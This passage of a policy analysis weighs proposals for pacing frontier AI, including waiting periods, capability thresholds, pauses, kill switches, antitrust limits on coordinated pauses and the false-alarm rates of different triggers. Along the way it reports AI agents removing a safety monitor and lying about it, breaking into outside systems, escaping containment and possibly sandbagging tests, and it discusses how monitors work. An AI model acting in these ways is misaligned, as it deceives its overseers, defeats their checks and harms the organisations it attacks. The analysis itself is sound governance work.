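The lead on Epoch's index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. Fourteen days is less than a third of that. If a company waited 60 days before using a new model for capabilities research and its rivals did not, another model would usually take the lead before the wait ended, although some of the changes were between models from the same company. Losing the lead is a much weaker objection to a legally required wait than to a long voluntary one, because rivals would have to wait too.

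Waiting periods can also be judged against how long it takes to learn something about a new model. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out Critical cyber skill in Astra to concluding that Astra had it, so a 14-day wait would have ended too soon. METR's investigation of Anthropic took 78 days, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. METR was studying the whole company, so an investigation of a single model might be quicker. On this evidence, 60 to 90 days is a reasonable starting range, and 14 days is too short for much outside scrutiny.

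Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, calls Anthropic's offer of a 14-day wait "so lame I can hardly find words for it". He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control. Six such waits would then delay that point by 84 days. On the same assumptions, the waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants from Congress would delay it by 360 to 540 days.

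Häggström criticizes Amodei for being unwilling to adopt the longer wait unless competitors must do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its rivals do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", which the writer Scott Alexander has argued against.

Amodei replies that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He also thinks stopping would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Freedom Bunker reports his estimate that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If each generation lost a full 60 days and Chinese developers never waited, three generations would use up a six-month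 lead, and six would use up nearly all of a 12-month lead.

Amodei wants the United States to protect that lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off remote access from China to data centres, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). President Trump, by contrast, has used Chinese competition to argue for lighter rules.

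Häggström counts only the calendar time gained, but a wait could be worth more if people used it to find and fix a serious problem. However, neither version requires anyone to learn anything before the wait ends. An agency could extend Amodei's version, but nobody outside Anthropic can extend the 14-day one. Häggström's criticism is therefore fair, even if a short wait is better than none.

The delay to Anthropic's next training run is three times as long as its waiting period and has a clearer purpose. The company postponed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage, from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Dozens of technical staff have already moved to areas such as security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are due to follow.

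He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so at least one rival was moving quickly. But unlike this one-time delay, a waiting period would apply to every major model.

### OpenAI's shared thresholds

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, a few hours after Amodei's essay. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman set out two principles. The first is to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is that developers should pass each capability threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards.

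This second principle is an if-then commitment for the whole industry. Amodei's fifth principle has a similar structure but would let the government block training or deployment when capability outruns safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that OpenAI leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what governments would do.

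OpenAI would define the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and other evaluations. Perplexity is of little use for the first principle, however, because it does not compare a model's intelligence with a person's.

The first threshold would require the developer to show that it can monitor the model. Developers now do this partly with chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI chose this test because more capable models have become harder to monitor. It has some evidence of this from its own products. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that a GPT-6 Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it.

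Monitorability is a better release condition than a date because it concerns the danger itself, but it still needs a numerical threshold and someone to verify it. In his earlier essay, Pachocki gave an example of a suitable milestone, which was developing a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Reuters found that he had not specified the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The statement of 30 November still provides no numerical threshold, verifier or penalty.

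OpenAI could have offered a provisional version. It expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70, so a first limit of 0.72 would stop developers shortly before that point. To go beyond the limit, a developer might have outside testers plant 300 examples of hidden misbehaviour among the model's normal work. If the monitor caught all 300, the testers could be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of similar cases. Passing this test would be necessary but not sufficient, because a model might hide real misbehaviour more skilfully than the planted examples.

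Altman and Brockman have a fair reason for wanting common rules. They write that OpenAI's September pause had "a real competitive cost", and that the company makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. They also concede that applying the standards will take some judgement. The lack of a verifier therefore matters more, because each developer would be judging its own model.

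### Power for regulators and incumbents

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He argues that it explains at length how to align AI but not how to align the officials who would control the kill switch. He also expects the largest companies, which can afford large legal teams, to write the rules and keep others out. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO wants the government to decide* (2026) notes that Amodei would give regulators more power only months after the Trump administration targeted his company.

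However, the government already has some of this power, as it showed with Fable 5, and a law could limit its use as well as authorise it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that lawmakers' plans for kill switches don't make clear who would use one, what it would turn off and when this would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act does name the official and the possible measures, but it defines an incident too loosely to make clear when those measures would be justified.

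The worry that such rules would favor incumbents is only partly convincing. The AI Kill Switch Act would cover a start-up only if it earned $500 million from a very expensive system, so the law would not stop it from getting started. Large companies can still influence the details. Anthropic's draft, for example, would make the company's own models harder to suspend and would replace some state rules it must now follow.

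Hot Air goes further and alleges that the outside evaluators would come from a network with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. Independence is a concern when developers can choose and pay their evaluators. But METR, the best-known evaluator, took no payment for its investigation of Anthropic and criticised the company's public report. Congress could make evaluators more independent by having the regulator assign them and pay them from a fee on developers.

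Mowshowitz thinks the proposals are too weak. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he calls even the best of Anthropic's practices "woefully inadequate" and asks what would give the required risk reports and tests any force. He argues that a company determined to game a risk report could probably do so, and that laboratories have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised. But he agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to regulate frontier AI and that following a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits.

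### A ban and the missing exit criteria

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar reject pacing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Casar answered Amodei's essay by writing, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". Their bill would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Tom's Hardware reports that Sanders has proposed a 20-year prison sentence for anyone who develops superintelligence, comparable to the penalty for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

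Klaassen and Frazier cite a Politico poll in which half of American adults said AI development should be paused. A ban would avoid the question of how long to wait, but it would still need a trigger. Nobody can observe whether an AI is too powerful to control until someone has built it, so officials would have to use a proxy such as training compute or test scores. They might act too late if they set the limit high, but a low limit would ban many systems that people could control.

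Amodei rejects a general pause as both infeasible and undesirable. Mowshowitz asks him to separate these objections by saying whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant developer joined. If he would, his disagreement with Casar is largely about China and verification, and new evidence on either could narrow it. If he wouldn't, they disagree about whether developers can make superintelligence safe at all.

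Calls for a pause often omit the conditions for ending it. In June, Anthropic proposed a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, loosely modeled on a nuclear missile treaty, but gave few specifics, according to Scientific American. It did say that the leading laboratories would need to take part and prove that they had slowed down. Both conditions are needed for a pause to hold, but neither is a criterion for ending it.

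A pause should start with criteria for ending it. Supporters of a pause can reply that nobody yet knows what evidence would show that a much more capable system is safe, and that finding out is one purpose of stopping. That is a good reason to let the criteria change during the pause. A law could set a first test, name the body that judges it and require that body to publish revised criteria by a fixed date. Without these provisions, each developer would face pressure to resume as soon as a competitor did.

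## How the market rules and the AI rules compare

Stock-market halts have a published threshold and a known end, which most of the AI proposals lack. That is partly because regulators have had nearly forty years to revise the rules, and partly because their problem is easier. An exchange watches a public price, while an AI developer has to infer what a model can do from tests it may run only every few months.

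| | Market-wide halt | Company disclosure | Developers' pauses in 2026 | AI incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | A fall in a public index | A listed event, or news that matters to investors | An incident, a private test result, or doubt about one | Serious harm, or certain kinds of deception |
| How often anyone checks | Every second | As events happen | At release or every few months; continuously for some incidents | As the developer notices them |
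| Who decides | Nobody, because the rule is automatic | The company | Usually the company | The developer |
| Whom it binds | Every exchange and trader | One company | One company | One developer |
| How long it takes | At least 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | Usually four business days to file | 11 days to several weeks | 24 hours to 15 days to report |
| How it ends | The time runs out and an auction sets a price | The company publishes the news | The company judges its safeguards good enough | The developer files, with follow-up reports in the EU |

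### Where the comparison holds

*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) is one of the few papers to compare AI oversight directly with circuit breakers. It proposes automatic brakes for a hypothetical controlled market in which many AI agents trade with one another. Monitors would watch for signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of resources. The response could start with limits on the busiest agents and extend to a pause on all non-essential activity. Full operation could resume once someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

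A circuit breaker suits this case because data arrive continuously and agents can do damage faster than people can respond. It might also have suited OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026, in which agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. The agents were supposed to work separately, so OpenAI could have set the limit on messages between them at zero.

Exchanges kept their thresholds up to date by switching from points to percentages. This approach is harder to apply to a sudden gain in a new AI model, because a developer may have only a few measurements a year and a 10% rise in a benchmark score can be trivial at one level and alarming at another.

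*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes measuring how close AI is to danger by how long it would take to get there. The nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that country at least a year away from a bomb. Similarly, the post would limit AI so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from the permitted models to gravely dangerous ones. Time is a sensible unit because it shows how long others would have to respond. But the limit depends on a disputed forecast. The post says full recursive self-improvement may be only one or two years away, and therefore proposes destroying the weights of some existing models, including GPT-6. Someone who expects it in twenty years would see no reason to destroy them.

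A pause can also do harm by stopping too much. In August 2015, pauses in trading individual shares left traders without the prices they needed to value funds. An AI pause can do similar harm if it stops the research needed to end it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) distinguishes a pause in which all of a developer's computing serves customers from one in which the computing freed from capability research goes to safety research.

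An illustrative model by the economist Li Gan suggests how much this choice could matter. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes that a developer normally puts 50% of its computing into capability research and 5% into safety research, and that

speed of safety learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

If all computing serves customers, the safety share is zero and learning runs at half its normal speed. If the freed computing goes to safety, the share is 55% and learning runs at about 2.2 times normal speed. Under Gan's other assumptions, the knowledge gained in a six-month pause would cut the danger at each later level of capability by about 23% in the first case and 67% in the second. Nobody has measured these quantities, but the example shows why a rule should specify what the developer must do during a pause as well as what it must stop.

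### Where it breaks down

A market halt gives traders time to absorb public news. During an AI pause, people often have to discover things that nobody yet knows, so a fixed time limit is a poor guide to when the pause should end. The time needed also varies enormously. OpenAI's engineers found and repaired specific holes in its network during the 11-day pause in September. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a worldwide halt that would last until the field had "justified confidence" that it could proceed without catastrophe, which might take decades of research.

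Existing law gives little guidance on when to stop an AI system or when to restart it. In *The Law of Stop* (2026), law professor Oren Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Only seven had binding requirements on stopping, and none gave a complete account of when operation may resume. Perez sees the staged return of Fable 5, after Anthropic trained a new classifier, as an example of the structured reopening that the rules neglect.

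Testing an AI model can also cause harm, unlike checking the S&P 500, because a tester who wants to know whether a model can break into computers has to let it try. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test, and Claude's three intrusions also happened during tests. A rule that requires more frequent testing therefore needs to require secure test environments too.

An exchange can stop trading because orders have to pass through it, and AI has no equivalent point of control. Perez had two language models classify about 1,200 recorded incidents of AI harm and found that in roughly 80% of them nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, what was missing was mostly the technical means for agents and physical systems, and mostly legal authority for harms such as fraud. Perez adds that only its momentum makes a train hard to stop, but a capable agent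 can work against the mechanism meant to stop it and corrupt the evidence for stopping it. This is a reason not to treat a kill switch as a circuit breaker, although outright rejections of the market comparison are hard to find.

The most important difference is that when one laboratory pauses, its rivals keep working. A company that is ahead can use its lead to do safety work, but the size of the lead limits how long it can do so. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, calls this careful use of an advantage "burning a lead".

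In Gan's model of two countries, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that stops. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from techniques that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. Competing American laboratories are probably closer to this second case, and many start less than six months apart.

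Computing capacity also keeps growing during a pause. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. If both countries paused for two years and the follower then secretly resumed, it would catch up in 5.7 months instead of 12. Detecting a breach in time would cost more as this interval shrank. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost of monitoring after about 19 months. Verified safety research on both sides extends that period to 25.5 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 31.8.

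These dates depend on assumed payoffs, but the mechanism is plausible whenever chips keep accumulating. Markets have a milder version of the problem when sell orders build up during a halt, as may have happened in October 1997.

### What a magnet effect would look like in AI

Traders who fear that a halt will stop them from selling may sell early and trigger the halt. A developer that expects a pause has similar reasons to act first, and more ways to do so.

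A company could release a model early, before a new rule takes effect or a test is due. No account of the 2026 pauses describes a company doing this, but none was written to find such cases. To detect an early release, outsiders would need to know the planned date as well as the actual one, and companies seldom publish their plans. Companies would gain less from launching early if the trigger applied when training finished.

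Splitting a gain to stay below a threshold would be even harder to detect, because developers already release models in small steps, and customers' demand for regular improvements is enough to explain that. There is no public evidence that a developer has split a gain for this purpose. As with waiting periods, comparing each model with the last fully assessed one would remove much of the temptation.

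A developer could also test its models less rigorously. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies might deliberately make their models underperform on tests of AI research skill. It thinks testers could often catch this by training the model further on the same tasks and by having AI auditors search the company's research for signs of it. There is no known case of a developer doing this, but Perez recalls that Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to cheat on emissions tests.

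Of the options, moving a model to internal use has the most suggestive precedents. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, and the company had no plan to release its stronger "Model 2". These cases show that powerful models can stay internal, but they don't show that a trigger caused it. The AI Futures Project has proposed a rule that would reverse the incentive to keep models internal. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training some minimum time earlier, such as nine months. They would then probably sell each model to the public before using it to build the next.

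Unlike traders, developers can rewrite the rule. A promise that a company can revise by itself is least reliable when keeping it becomes expensive. Anthropic withdrew its broad promise to pause in February 2026, the same month its staff began using Mythos Preview. It gave other reasons for the change, and the timing alone does not show that the new model prompted it.

Two companies' decisions are some evidence against a strong magnet effect. OpenAI applied its Critical level to Astra cautiously, and Anthropic declared its threshold for automated research met partly because of expected progress. But neither decision forced the company into a long pause. Developers would have more reason to avoid a threshold that forced one, so we can't infer much from these cases about how they would behave under stricter rules.

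Researchers could test statistically whether an unusual number of models score just below a published threshold. Economists studying the market effect had eight years of trading data. At about ten major releases a year, collecting equivalent AI data would take many years. Evaluators inside AI companies could learn more quickly by comparing test plans and release dates before and after a rule took effect.

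### Coordinated pausing and antitrust law

If rivals are the main obstacle to a pause, the obvious remedy is for them to stop together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for this in 2023. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out its five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. Whenever a model fails, its developer stops training it further, stops developing and deploying similar models, and publishes no related research.
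3. Other developers receive notice and do the same.
4. During the pause, researchers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

The scheme has an incident-like notice, a level trigger and a release condition, but it does not set the thresholds. It also addresses an incentive problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing laboratories that make in 18 months the progress that would take 69 months under a common rule. Requiring each laboratory to spend 25% of its computing on safety, without coordinating their pace, lowers the modelled risk of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. Coordination lowers it to 4.1%. These figures come from an illustrative calibration, so they support the direction of the effect much better than its size.

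Carlsmith argues that such cooperation may be easier than it looks. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if a rival country does, and 10% if both hold back. Count a surviving world led by your country as worth 1, one led by the rival as worth *v*, and a shared one as halfway between. If the rival holds back, the two choices are worth

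rush = 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

hold back = 0.9 × (1 + *v*) ÷ 2

If the rival holds back, holding back is better for you whenever *v* is above about 0.11. If the rival rushes, you do better by rushing too. Each side therefore wants to match the other, and most needs assurance about what the other will do. Carlsmith stresses that the result depends on the numbers and that a country that dismisses the danger may rush regardless.

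Companies face the additional problem that giving each other this assurance may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to restrict output without weighing their benefits. For most other agreements, they apply the "rule of reason" and compare the benefits to competition with the harm. Felstead assesses four versions of the pausing scheme:

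- **Voluntary pausing.** Each developer decides alone, under public pressure. The legal risk is low because there is no agreement.
- **A contract.** Developers promise one another to commission tests, report failures and pause. The risk is considerable, since a court could see this as a plain restriction of output.
- **A shared auditor.** Each developer separately promises the same auditor to pause if its own model or a competitor's fails. This may restrict output in the same way, but an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason.
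- **A legal requirement.** Developers that pause because the law tells them to do not break antitrust law.

A published numerical trigger therefore has a legal advantage as well as a practical one, because an arrangement between competitors looks less like a cartel when they have less discretion over when everyone stops. OpenAI's shared thresholds could work through a contract or a shared auditor, while Amodei's proposed waiting period would be required by law.

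Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that Amodei's September essay acknowledged that some coordination might need government mediation or antitrust waivers. Within a week of the essay, on 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that their case relies largely on the companies' leaders publicly supporting the essay on the day it appeared. American courts generally require an actual agreement, and the plaintiffs may struggle to show more than parallel statements.

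The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, distrusted companies that sought new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver merely to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 policy statement already gives companies some reassurance about sharing technical information on cyber threats, but does not settle whether they can coordinate release dates or the pace of development. By that reasoning, the notice in Alaga and Schuett's third step is probably lawful now, but the joint pause that follows may not be.

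Lawyers disagree about how antitrust law applies to an agreement between AI companies to slow down. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director at the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe increase output and qualify as restrictions incidental to a legitimate collaboration. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies created a problem by presenting the slowdown as the goal, when they could have emphasised joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a consequence.

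The same article describes a European case that shows why regulators are wary. Carmakers cooperated on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required, and were fined about $1 billion. A shared AI safety standard could go wrong in the same way if companies agreed not to exceed it.

On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) dismissed this as "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown needed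 special protection. A law that requires the pause would avoid most of this uncertainty.

### The trigger types and the events of 2026

The events of 2026 allow a rough test of each type of trigger. The thresholds below were chosen with hindsight, so the test can show how the types differ but not how accurate a future rule would be.

A level trigger set at completing UK AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated network would have fired for Mythos Preview and then for GPT-5.5, which was publicly available by June. It would probably fire for most leading models after that, so it would soon stop working as an alarm and become a permanent requirement for safeguards. OpenAI's own Critical level fired for Astra on 1 September, two days before the release began, but never for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion.

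Whether a jump trigger set at 20 percentage points fires can depend on the benchmark. Mythos Preview scored 16 points higher than Opus 4.6 on CyberGym, which would not have fired the trigger, but 30 points higher in complete attacks on AISI's network, which would have. On ARC-AGI-3, the trigger would have fired for Claude Opus 5 in July as well as for Astra in September. There is no sign that anyone restricted Opus 5 because of its score, so the July result looks like a false alarm.

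Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the pace of progress is also a kind of trigger for sudden gains. Anthropic did not declare it met until 10 November, 118 days after the date by which METR thought the company had plausibly crossed it.

An incident trigger would have given the earliest warning of the attack on Hugging Face. A trigger that required OpenAI to stop the work concerned after unauthorised internet access would have applied on 26 May, 46 days before the attack. Whether this would have prevented the attack would have depended on how much work OpenAI stopped and how well it fixed the problem. The same trigger would have applied to the escape on 20 September, but not to Astra in early August, when the concern was what the model might be able to do.

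False alarms would be common under a broad definition of an incident. Early versions of Mythos caused a few dozen significant incidents inside Anthropic, and by late October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions by its agents. A developer that stopped everything after each event would rarely be able to operate. The Fable 5 jailbreak would have set off a trigger for any successful jailbreak, but not one limited to jailbreaks that provide help unavailable from other models, if Anthropic's tests were right.

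The "cannot rule out" trigger worked well for Astra, firing 25 days before OpenAI confirmed the Critical level. A strict version would probably have caught Mythos Preview too, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it. It might also have fired for GPT-5.6 Sol, since OpenAI admitted that its tests could not capture every use. Sol's public release 13 days after its preview began suggests that this would have been a false alarm, but the July escape weakens that conclusion, since Holland & Knight says about 5% of the agents in it were running Sol.

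Unless the developer keeps building harder tests, however, this trigger will eventually fire for every release.

### False alarms, reports and pauses

Suppose developers release 10 models a year, one of which is dangerous. A test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones.

true alarms = 1 × 0.9 = 0.9 a year

false alarms = 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 a year

Two out of three alarms are false, although the test sounds accurate, and the test misses about one dangerous model in ten. If only one model in 100 is dangerous, the same test produces 22 false alarms for every true one.

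Whether that is acceptable depends on how much it costs to pause after an alarm. The test produces 2.7 alarms for every 0.9 dangerous models it catches, or three alarms per dangerous model caught. If a dangerous release would cause $10 billion of damage and a pause would prevent it, pausing after every alarm is worthwhile as long as each pause costs less than about $3.3 billion.

Suppose a more sensitive test catches 99% of dangerous models but flags half of the safe ones. It catches 0.09 more dangerous models a year but raises 2.8 more alarms, or 31 for each extra model caught. Pausing after those extra alarms is worthwhile only if a pause costs less than about $320 million. A confidential report costs far less than that, so a regulator can reasonably use the sensitive test for reports and the stricter one for pauses.

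False alarms do more harm when companies pause jointly. In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, a false alarm about one company's model makes its competitors pause too, so with five companies, 1.8 false alarms a year would cause nine unnecessary company pauses.

A second test can reduce false alarms. Suppose an alarm leads to a report and a brief hold, followed by an independent test of the same accuracy. If developers pause for longer only when both tests flag the model, true alarms fall to 0.81 a year and false ones to 0.36, so about 69% of the long pauses would be justified, compared with 33% before. But the two tests together would miss 19% of dangerous models instead of 10%. The second test would also remove fewer false alarms if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first.

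Jump triggers are therefore best suited to prompting reports and re-testing. They depend heavily on the benchmark and the baseline, but they can reveal a change that fixed levels would miss. The same is true of triggers based on growth in training compute or falls in perplexity. The report should reach the regulator within days and include the scores, so that officials can decide whether the model needs a second test.

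Level triggers are better suited to holding back a release because they can specify the dangerous skill and the safeguards required before release. When a test can no longer rule out such a skill, the developer should impose temporary restrictions while it builds a harder test, as OpenAI did with Astra. Without a duty to build that test, the restrictions could last indefinitely or end for no good reason.

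If an agent crosses a security boundary, the affected work should stop immediately, since stopping one run does little harm compared with letting an attack continue. Less serious incidents should be reported, and a pattern of them should lead to a wider pause.

All of these triggers except compute can usually be met only once a model exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that this is too late, because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. The objection is serious if a model might escape during training, and it is a reason to test at intervals during a large run. It is weaker when the danger comes from outside users, since the developer can still withhold the finished model from them.
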